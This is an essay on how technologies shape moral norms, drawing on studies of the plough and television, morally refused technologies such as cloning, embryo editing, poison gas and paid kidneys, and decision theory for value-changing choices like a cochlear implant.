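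Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any of these effects. Their controls for broad geographical trends absorb about three-quarters of the variation in plough ancestry, so even a real effect would be hard to detect.

Other studies support the link between the plough and gender inequality. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, also allows for resemblance between neighbours, using a different method, and still finds the link. Vu also finds that plough ancestry does not predict how many men work, so it isn't just a sign of a weak labour market. FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a machine-learning analysis by Baiardi and Naghi (2024) that found a larger effect on women's employment than the original study did.

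The smallest figure in the table may be the most trustworthy. It comes from census records of over four million women in eight countries and compares women from different ethnic groups living in the same district, so differences between Europe and Africa can't explain it. But it isn't conclusive, because ethnic groups in one district can differ in much besides their ancestors' tools. There was no clear effect in Mongolia, where people lived mainly from herding, or in the Philippines, where the researchers could not explain its absence.

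### Norms that outlast the plough

Hardly any of the people in these surveys had ever used a plough. If the effect is real, the norm has lasted generations longer than the work that produced it. Alesina and colleagues suggest several reasons. People use beliefs about men's and women's roles as rules of thumb, which save them from thinking through each decision. A society may also write its beliefs into laws on property or voting, or specialise in industries that employ mostly men, either of which keeps the beliefs useful.

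To separate the effect of beliefs from that of laws and industries, the researchers studied people born in the United States or Europe to immigrant parents. These people live under the same laws as their neighbours but may have learned different values at home. In the United States, daughters of immigrants from plough countries were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than daughters of immigrants from countries without the plough. A married woman was also less likely to work if her husband's parents came from a plough country. In Europe, children of immigrants from plough countries were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to think men had more right than women to scarce jobs.

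These differences are a third to a half as large as those in the wider comparisons. The researchers conclude that values passed down in families may explain about that share of the plough's effect. They caution that immigrants are not typical of the people in the countries they left, and that some live in communities that recreate the old country's informal rules.

Vu finds this part of the evidence more fragile than the comparison between countries. The estimates become much less precise once Vu accounts for some cultures holding on to tradition more firmly than others. Vu measures this by how much the climate varied between 500 and 1900, on the theory that tradition is a better guide in a stable environment. The measure comes from a 2021 study by Giuliano and Nunn. A replication of that study, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major inconsistencies between the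 study's description of its methods and its computer code.

*Persistence a critical review* (2023), published on the website of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, looks at many studies of this type. It estimates that a difference of one standard deviation in a typical historical cause shifts a modern outcome by about 0.28 standard deviations. The plough's estimated effect on women's employment is somewhat larger, at 0.38. The review also warns that many of these correlations could be spurious.

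Even if the plough left a lasting mark, the norm has changed quickly. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%. That 21-point rise is larger than the whole gap that the main comparison attributes to the plough. So even a very old norm can change within a generation, much as the norm against premarital sex did.

### Soap operas and cable television

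Television is easier to study than the plough because it arrived recently and at different times in different places, so researchers can follow the same place before and after television.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied Brazil, where one network, Globo, had an effective monopoly on producing soap operas, called novelas. Families in the novelas were much smaller than real Brazilian families. Most of the leading female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the others had one. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so census data from 1970 to 1991 could show whether births fell when it arrived.

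Access to the Brazilian television network Globo made a woman about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. Brazil's birth rate was falling steeply throughout this period, and Globo accounts for only a small part of the decline.

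Parents in areas with Globo also tended to name their children after characters in the novelas, so they were evidently paying attention to the stories. This suggests that television did more to reduce births than give people something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues treat the characters as role models. Their data cover births, however, and a woman may have fewer children because she has learned that it is possible, without changing her view of how many children a good wife ought to have.

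*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) measured attitudes directly, using repeated interviews with the same people in rural India over three years, during which some villages got cable television. After cable arrived, women reported more say in household decisions. They thought it acceptable in fewer situations for a husband to beat his wife, and fewer of them said they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births.

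Some of these changes were as large as the difference between women whose education differed by about five years. They brought village attitudes much closer to those in towns. The evidence on schooling is weaker, and *The Power of TV* calls the apparent rise in enrolment among younger children only suggestive.

Cable companies did not choose villages at random, so villages that were already changing might have got cable sooner. Jensen and Oster counter that attitudes in these villages had not been changing differently before cable came. A harder problem is that they relied on what women told interviewers. Women who watched a lot of urban television may have learned which answers educated people approve of and given them without believing them. The fall in births makes it less likely that only the answers changed.

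The programmes probably mattered more than the television set. Cable showed rural households social norms that were often more progressive than their own, according to *The Power of TV*, 3ie's page for Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones's re-analysis of the Indian study. Programmes that showed large families and obedient wives might have strengthened the existing norms. Neither study tests this, because nobody assigned different programmes to different villages.

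### Does each energy source select its own values?

The historian Ian Morris makes a much larger claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He recalls that in a Greek village in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. Someone asked why she wasn't riding, and the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the villagers held values that had made sense in farming societies for thousands of years.

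Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values succeed there, or, as he writes, that "each age gets the thought it needs". This extends the idea of a moral niche to all of human history. Foragers live in small, mobile bands in which nobody can accumulate much, so they value equality, but they are fairly tolerant of violence. Farming needs a lot of organised labour, and farming societies that accepted kings, lords and the authority of husbands outcompeted those that didn't. Industrial societies, which run on fossil fuels, do better with large markets and educated, mobile workers, so they came to favour political and sexual equality and to condemn violence.

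This theory is much harder to test than the effect of a television signal. It has only three stages, and most societies that adopted fossil fuels were trading with, conquering or imitating each other at the time. Some societies also fit the theory poorly. The male citizens of ancient Athens prized political equality although they lived in a farming society, and Nazi Germany rejected it although it ran on coal. Morris can answer that competition eventually eliminates values that don't suit an energy source, but a theory that allows exceptions to last for generations is difficult to refute.

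The plough study supports Morris in one respect, since it also traces sexual inequality to farming. It fits his account poorly in other respects, because it finds differences between farmers with hoes and farmers with ploughs, whom Morris puts in the same category, and suggests that farming values can survive well into the age of fossil fuels.

Four critics reply to Morris in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford suspects that the theory reflects the ideology of Morris's own society. The historian Jonathan Spence thinks Morris's broad categories miss what life in past societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the energy ran out. This is a fair question, since on Morris's account equality might not survive long.

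The most important objection to Morris's explanation comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who distinguishes the values people actually hold from the values they ought to hold. This is close to the distinction between social and ideal morality. People who value something think it really is good, so a farmer's wife who came to believe that she valued obedience only because it suited agriculture would lose her reason to obey. Morris's explanation therefore threatens the values it explains, including the modern belief in equality. Morris replies that the only moral values are the ones people actually hold.

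The disagreement between Morris and Korsgaard affects whether it is worth arguing about values before a new technology arrives. If Morris is right, the outcome depends mostly on which values help societies compete, and an early judgement will last only if it happens to suit the new conditions. If Korsgaard is right, people can discover that a value is mistaken even while it is useful. History can't settle which of them is right about moral truth, but it counts against the strongest form of Morris's claim, because the measured effects of particular technologies are much too small to rule out a role for arguments, laws and movements.

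Institutions can even reverse the direction of an effect. In the north-eastern United States in the early nineteenth century, women did little of the farm work. Because farms had so little use for their labour, many women went to work in the new factories, whereas on Boserup's theory they should have stayed at home. Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff showed this in a 1984 study, which Alesina and colleagues cite as an exception to their own findings.

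## Technologies that stayed morally rejected after they became possible

Philosophers writing about technomoral change usually pick examples in which a norm changed, such as the pill, the ventilator and the pistol. These examples are a poor guide to how often norms change. If a hundred inventions each threatened a norm and ten overturned it, an accurate book about those ten could still leave readers thinking that inventions usually overturn the norms they threaten.

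An account of technomoral change should also compare the technologies people adopted with those they could use but mostly don't because they think it would be wrong. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, including some that contemporaries thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need investigation. A list like this is biased towards finding restraint, because someone looking for it may count technologies that failed for other reasons. Early electric cars, for example, probably lost to petrol mainly because their batteries were poor.

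*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter definition. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for something other than imminent harm to themselves, such as ethics or risks to distant people. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the group's case studies, which cover geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Nuclear power shows that the definition is hard to apply, because cost and people's fears for their own safety also held it back.

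A technology therefore counts as morally refused only if it works or nearly works, somebody wants it enough to pay for it or take risks for it, and people forgo it largely because they think it is wrong. Safety objections can count as moral when the danger falls on someone else, such as a future child, but they may not last once the technology becomes safer.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult animal and the only lamb they had produced from 277 eggs. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked a bioethics commission for advice. In June the commission concluded that trying to clone a child would be immoral at that time, mainly because of the danger to the child. Its members could not agree on the other objections, and they proposed that any ban should expire after a few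 years so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

Leon Kass, who had earlier criticized IVF, wanted a permanent ban on human cloning. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), he argued that disgust can express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. But his own feelings about IVF had become less intense within a decade, so disgust at a new technology is not a reliable sign that people will go on rejecting it.

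Disgust at human cloning has faded much less. In 2001 Gallup found that 7% of Americans considered human cloning morally acceptable, and over the next two decades the figure stayed below one in five. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have done the same. The United States has no federal ban, because members of Congress who wanted to ban cloning babies could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well.

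The same disagreement prevented a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloning babies, and all UN members had agreed on its terms, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But the Bush administration wanted to ban research cloning too, while Britain and others allowed it. The UN's legal committee eventually recommended a declaration against all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The committee vote was 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005).

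Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed in December 2002 to have produced one but never allowed an independent test. The refusal to clone people has therefore held without a treaty, which suggests that something other than international law sustained it.

Weak demand is the most obvious possible explanation for why human cloning has stayed morally rejected. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. In a 1997 Time/CNN poll, 7% of Americans said they would clone themselves if they had the chance, whereas in 1978 more than half told Gallup they would use IVF if they needed it. The gap is wide, though the polls asked different questions. Cloning also only just counts as feasible. Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep until 2018,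 and most of their attempts failed.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing the genes of an embryo is a better test because it has investors. The changes can pass to all of the resulting child's descendants. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a good way to keep it from reaching a child. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that the girls were not immune.

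Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then added a specific ban to its criminal code. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the ban a retrospective justification for jailing him. According to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, this is the only publicly known case of edited embryos leading to births.

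In the United States, the ban depends on a provision of about 100 words that Congress attaches to a spending bill each year. The provision bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. The ban nearly lapsed in 2019, when a draft bill left it out. AAMC's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* reports that a House committee restored it by voice vote.

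In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: editing embryos is unsafe, there is no global ethical consensus or adequate regulation, and patients have no compelling need for it. They also proposed denying funding and academic credit to researchers who break the rules, and restricting access to equipment and materials. The organisations have their own interest in a moratorium, because they work on treatments for people already born and fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage their field.

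The medical need for embryo editing is small. A couple at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. The numbers are larger elsewhere. A report by American and British academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

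Some enthusiasts draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that curing disease offered hardly any benefit and that editing embryos was only worthwhile for enhancement. Berry said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. An organiser told Undark that a more intelligent generation might have a better chance of surviving artificial intelligence. Scientists doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, since it depends on a great many genes, but the hope of smarter children attracts people who would otherwise have no reason to pay for a treatment that so few couples need.

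NPR (2025) reported on the first company to announce that it wanted to create gene-edited babies. Its co-founder Cathy Tie named the company the Manhattan Project. Stein (2025) reported that the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely thought Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things was especially dangerous here because "the things you are breaking are babies". He Jiankui, by then out of prison, was also vowing to resume work.

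Commercial interest in gene-edited babies has not yet led to any known pregnancy. According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, and a Californian rival, Bootstrap Bio, both closed within about a year, citing money issues and internal conflict. Another company, Preventive, says it is doing only pre-clinical research. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which is trying to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

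Most official opinion still opposes heritable genome editing. In July 2026 Japan made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to ten years in prison, although basic research remains legal, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call for a moratorium in response to the new companies. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt made the same case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. Meanwhile the science is improving. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University corrected harmful variants in human embryos fairly efficiently, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, though the researchers cautioned against using the technique in patients.

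A ten-year moratorium on editing postpones it, and many of the arguments for the moratorium could stop applying. The case against IVF became much weaker once healthy children had been born. The same could happen with editing, although showing that it is safe would take longer because some harms might appear only in later generations.

Public opinion would not necessarily prevent gene editing in babies. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, a majority in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People who gave both answers are unlikely to have a settled view.

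### Poison gas and blinding lasers

Chemical weapons were morally rejected early, and that rejection broke down but later recovered. The political scientist Richard Price traces this history in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells yet. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, refused to agree, seeing no reason to think gas crueller than torpedoing a ship at night and drowning its crew.

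Mahan had a point, and Price does not think the cruelty of gas fully explains why people came to regard it as worse than burning or shelling soldiers. Price argues that the early ban helped to set gas apart as a special category. The German army still released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, arguing that the agreement covered only shells, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. But when governments banned its use again in 1925, they could treat it as something that civilised nations had already condemned.

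In the Second World War the main powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it on the battlefields of Europe, even as the Nazis used gas to murder people in extermination camps. Each side feared retaliation, but Price argues that this fear alone can't explain the restraint, because American forces also refrained late in the Pacific war, when Japan had little capacity to respond and gas might have saved many American lives in attacks on fortified islands.

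States that violated the taboo usually used gas against victims who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and then against its own Kurdish population. Price thinks the taboo's association with "civilised" warfare made it easier to use gas on peoples whom the attackers considered uncivilised. Governments that used gas typically denied it, which suggests that they expected condemnation.

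The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession as well as use and introduced inspections. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks. In 2023, however, the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles.

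The historian Bret Devereaux offered a less flattering explanation in a 2020 essay, arguing that modern armies lose little by giving up gas because they protect their soldiers against it and rely on speed and precise explosives. Armies that fight more slowly against poorly equipped opponents still find gas useful, and they are the ones that have kept using it. This explanation fits the use of gas in Syria well, but it is harder to apply to the 1940s, when several governments thought gas useful enough to produce in enormous quantities.

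Governments banned blinding lasers before the weapons were widely used. The Red Cross began campaigning in the late 1980s against weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that prohibits them. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was about to buy its own. The Pentagon dropped its objections shortly before the agreement and then cancelled the Army's programme.

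Critics of the ban found it strange to forbid blinding a soldier whom the laws of war allow an army to kill. Supporters replied that a laser could permanently blind large numbers of people, with no treatment available, for little military gain. Governments settled this moral question in advance partly because the ban was narrow and they gave up very little by accepting it. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and the protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by legitimate use.

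### Paying for kidneys

By contrast, patients would gain much from a larger supply of kidneys. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for one, and thousands die or become too ill for surgery each year. Some healthy people would sell one of theirs. The ban on paying them, like the dead donor rule, restricts how surgeons may get organs for transplants, a technology that people otherwise accept.

The American ban on organ sales began with a plan that a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, announced in 1983 to broker kidneys from paid living donors, including poor people from abroad. Congress made buying and selling organs a crime in 1984.

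The economist Alvin Roth uses the ban on kidney sales as a main example in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007). Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Repugnance can fade, as it did for lending money at interest, or grow, as it did for slavery. Opponents of kidney sales worry that poverty would coerce sellers, that a price would turn the body into merchandise, and that unpaid donations would decline.

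Roth also helped design a way around the ban. If a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but their blood types don't match, they can swap with another couple in the same position. Each donor gets something valuable in return, yet hardly anyone finds this repugnant, and in 2007 Congress confirmed that it was legal. The moral objection behind the ban led people to invent a substitute, although swaps supply far fewer kidneys than patients need.

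Iran is the only country with a legal, regulated system for paying living kidney donors. Since 1988 the state has paid them a fixed sum, and recipients usually add more. Iranian doctors reported that the waiting list had disappeared by 1999, but critics dispute this, partly because poor patients may never have been put on it. Most sellers are poor, and when the urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 of them for a study published in 2001, most said they would not sell a kidney again.

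In *Sacred Values?* (2015), Elías, Lacetera and Macis tested whether Americans' opinions on paying organ donors depend on the consequences of banning payment. They surveyed 3,417 people and told some of them how payments could relieve the organ shortage. Support for payment was 52% without this information and 71% with it. In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), the same economists asked people to judge payment systems that would produce different numbers of additional transplants. Many people supported or opposed payment regardless of the number, but about a fifth came to support it if the gain was large enough. People were also much more willing to accept payment by a public agency than direct payment by patients.

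Part of the opposition seems to concern fairness, which a well-designed system might satisfy, and part is a principle that no number of lives would outweigh. The ban has nevertheless lasted for more than forty years. Respondents had only a few minutes to think and heard no opposing arguments, so the 71% figure may not hold in a real political campaign.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion was one of the reasons. American leaders considered using these weapons in Korea, and some resented the constraint. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the administration had to remove the taboo somehow. The United States also held back in Vietnam, where its enemy had no nuclear weapons. American leaders did worry about drawing in China or the Soviet Union, but fear of retaliation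 can't fully explain their restraint.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. Only about one in five preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. In a later study by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

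These Americans did not have a nuclear taboo, if a taboo means that using the weapons is unthinkable. Tannenwald's evidence, however, is mostly about leaders, who would have to live with the decision, while survey respondents risk nothing. The surveys are stronger evidence against the idea that leaders hold back because voters would never forgive them. Nine countries possess nuclear weapons and threaten to use them, so the world has never rejected the technology itself.

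### Reflection or low temptation

The table compares the other refusals by features that could help them last.

| Refusal | The line | Main substitute | Who would gain by crossing it | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned babies | No transfer to a womb | IVF | A few would-be parents | A DNA test, if the family agrees |
| Edited babies | No transfer to a womb | Testing embryos | Few couples now, many if enhancement works | Difficult unless somebody talks |
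| Chemical weapons | No use or possession | Explosives | Armies facing unprotected enemies | Inspections and samples |
| Blinding lasers | No weapon designed to blind permanently | Other weapons | Few armies | Sales and injuries |
| Paid kidneys | No money | Dialysis, unpaid donation | Patients and sellers | Hospital checks, which sellers can deceive |

All five have a line that is easy to state. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can agree on "no gas" far more easily than on a limited amount, because any limit invites argument about why it isn't a little higher. The 14-day limit on embryo research was just as clear and still came under pressure, so clarity alone is evidently not enough to make a limit secure.

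A ban is also easier to maintain when few people are able to break it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop one from spreading. Inventors need capital and skilled colleagues, which are scarce in countries that flout international norms, but copying is easier. Chemical weapons are an example, since countries with modest industries have made them. Embryo editing may also become harder to contain, because much of the technique is already public. According to Undark, Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, and Preventive was reportedly considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

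Most of these refusals required giving up little. Few people wanted clones, and armies had other ways to kill. Such cases show that a moral verdict can last when people have little reason to abandon it, but anyone who wants to settle values before a transformative technology arrives is worried about cases where the reasons are strong. The ban on paying for kidneys is the main exception, because it has lasted even though payment would save lives. But Congress passed it within about a year of Jacobs's proposal, so it is better evidence that repugnance can last than that the results of careful reflection can.

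Japan refused heart transplants for 29 years before allowing them, which is a reason not to call any of these refusals permanent. About 29 years have now passed since the cloning of Dolly the sheep made human cloning a practical question. Human cloning will probably stay rejected for longer than heart transplants did, because there is far less demand for it.

The moral rejection of gene editing could come under much stronger pressure. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use the technology reluctantly if others do. A parent who has suffered racism, for example, might find it abhorrent to change a child's skin colour and still feel obliged to do it. Hurlbut credits the American spending rider with giving people time to decide whether the ban should become permanent, but he told Undark that scientists are losing interest in that discussion.

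## Choosing a technology that will change one's own values

Deciding whether to accept a technology is harder if using it will change the values by which one judges it. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly in individual decisions, such as whether to have a child.

Nora, a hypothetical forty-year-old, was born deaf and grew up signing. A surgeon has offered her a cochlear implant, which picks up sound and passes it to the hearing nerve as electrical signals. She has a good life among people who sign, and she isn't sure she wants to hear.

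### Where the standard rule fails

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option, estimates how likely and how good each one is, and picks the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × value

Suppose the implant has an 80% chance of giving Nora useful hearing and a 20% chance of giving her mostly noise. The 80% is generous, because people born deaf usually gain less from an implant in adulthood than in early childhood. The table shows made-up values out of 100.

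| Who gives the values | Useful hearing | Mostly noise | Expected utility of implant | No implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora now | 60 | 30 | 54 | 70 |
| Nora after years with the implant | 80 | 40 | 72 | 40 |

Nora should refuse the implant if she judges by her present values, since 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 is only 54. But after some years of hearing, she would care about different things, perhaps music and conversations with hearing colleagues. The implant is much better than going without it when judged by those later values.

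In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the standard rule fails for such decisions in two ways, one of which concerns knowledge. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her, so she has no reasonable way to put a value on it. Nora is in the same position with sound, so on Paul's view her 60 and 30 are not even rough estimates. A more cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would not help, because Nora would still need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

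The other failure is that Nora's present and later values disagree, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. This would remain a problem even if every number in the table were correct.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not know without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. A transformative experience does both. Tasting a strange food for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. In *Transformative Experiences*, Pereira (2025) asks whether people can choose transformative experiences rationally and in a way that is authentic to their own values. Nora's difficulty is that her current values are her own, and her future values will be too.

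A real case suggests that Paul has not exaggerated how much an implant can change. *'Transforming' self and world* (Finlay and Molano-Fisher, 2008) describes what happened when Patricia Molano-Fisher received one after fifty years of profound deafness. Her comfortable, familiar world became alien and noisy. Other people felt different to her, and she felt different to herself. She found the implant a mixed blessing.

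### What other people can tell her

Many critics think Nora could learn enough to fill in the table. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like depends on ordinary facts about the experience and the person, which people can know beforehand. For example, Nora can find out how many months of listening practice she would need, and she already knows how she copes with being tired. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out, this reply is weakest for a new sense, because nothing in Nora's past resembles hearing.

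Nora may not need to know what hearing is like, however. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they see. It would be rational to look. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew extends this idea to experiences that people value differently. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) summarises his proposal, on which Nora should treat the unknown value of hearing as one more uncertainty. If three-quarters of the people like her who gained useful hearing rate it at 90 and the rest at 50, she can use the average, 80.

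It is hard to know who is "like her". Sarah Moss points out that people can learn little from a statistic if they may belong to an unusual group. Deaf adults who have chosen implants probably had a stronger wish to hear than Nora does, so their ratings may be higher than hers would be.

Paul objects that a person who relies on statistics has to ignore her own feelings. If surveys show that parents are less satisfied than other people, Sally would have to stay childless even though she has always wanted a child. That would be a strange way to decide, but Sally can learn from a survey and still consider everything else she knows about herself.

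Paul raises a better objection with the story that opens her book, which she retells in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019). You have one chance to become a vampire. All the vampires you meet recommend it, including an old friend who was once disgusted by the idea of drinking blood. But the bite may have changed what they want, so you can't tell whether they have discovered something good or merely become creatures who like being vampires.

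Nora has the same problem with implant users. The average of 80 comes from people whom the implant has already changed, so it reflects her later values, not her present ones. To judge hearing by her present values, she would need to ask someone who has heard and still cares about what she cares about now. Someone who got an implant and later stopped using it might be one of the best people to ask, though that person may have had an unusually bad experience. Testimony and statistics can reduce Nora's ignorance a good deal, but they do not settle the conflict between her present and later values.

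### Discovery, small steps and aspiration

Paul argues that Nora should stop trying to predict how much she would enjoy hearing and ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. She can rationally choose the implant if she does and refuse it if she doesn't.

Choosing for the sake of discovery works well when little is at stake. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton says he would try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to find out what it is like, despite a good chance of disliking it. He risks only an unpleasant mouthful, whereas Nora would need an operation to get the implant and might lose some of her friendships. If she trusted the table, curiosity would justify the implant only if satisfying it were worth more than the 16 points by which her present values favour refusing. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that a desire for discovery gives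 no way to rank one discovery above another. Nora would also discover something by moving abroad and learning a new sign language.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that a theory of rational choice could cover such cases. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She uses the term "opting" for knowingly making a life-changing decision that is hard to undo. People can also drift into a new life through a series of small steps, none of which seems decisive.

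Since Nora can't work out the best option, Ullmann-Margalit would advise her to be reasonable instead, by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back. Couples do this when they live together before marrying. Nora can do it only partly. She could take off the outer part of the implant and be deaf again for as long as she liked, but the operation might destroy any natural hearing she has left.

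Small steps are also risky, because each may change her values a little. She could start by wearing the device for an hour a day and end up with a life she never decided to have. People usually adopt technologies this way, gradually and without deciding where to end up, as farmers did with the plough.

Callard thinks that people often work towards new values on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes someone who wants to appreciate wine but can't yet taste what is good about it. The beginner has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason based on a vague idea of a value that the person hopes to understand properly later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard sees parenthood the same way, because the decision to have a child usually comes in the middle of a long effort to become a parent.

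Nora's choice would make sense as aspiration if she already half wanted to love music. She could then accept months of unpleasant noise as part of learning, much as the beginner accepts wine that tastes sour. But the Nora in the table has no such wish, so aspiration does not make sense of her choice. Aspiring to a value also does not show that it is worth acquiring, since a recruit can aspire just as sincerely to the values of a criminal gang.

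### Adding up past, present and future selves

Pettigrew offers the most precise answer to the conflict of values. He developed it after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about his 2019 book, he recommends treating oneself as a group whose members are one's selves at different times. The value of an outcome is then a weighted sum of its value to each of them:

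U(outcome) = w₁ × u₁(outcome) + w₂ × u₂(outcome) + … + wₙ × uₙ(outcome)

Here u₁ is the value that one self gives the outcome, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The person then maximises expected utility as usual, using these combined values.

Suppose Nora's past selves shared her present values. Give her past and present selves a combined weight of w, which leaves 1 − w for her later, hearing self:

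implant: 54w + 72(1 − w) = 72 − 18w

no implant: 70w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 30w

The two are equal when w is two-thirds, so Nora should get the implant if her past and present selves have less than two-thirds of the weight, and refuse if they have more.

The formula does not supply the weights, and Pettigrew's project page at the University of Bristol describes choosing them as the major work of the book. If Nora expects to live to eighty and counts every year equally, each side gets half the weight and she should have the operation. But she might reasonably give less weight to a self whose values she rejects. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and asks his wife to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. The socialist would give his rich, conservative later self no weight.

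Pettigrew compares the weighted sum to combining many climate scientists' forecasts of sea level. The comparison is not very close. The scientists are estimating the same quantity, so an average may cancel out their errors. Nora's two selves may have no errors to cancel, because both may be right about what they care about.

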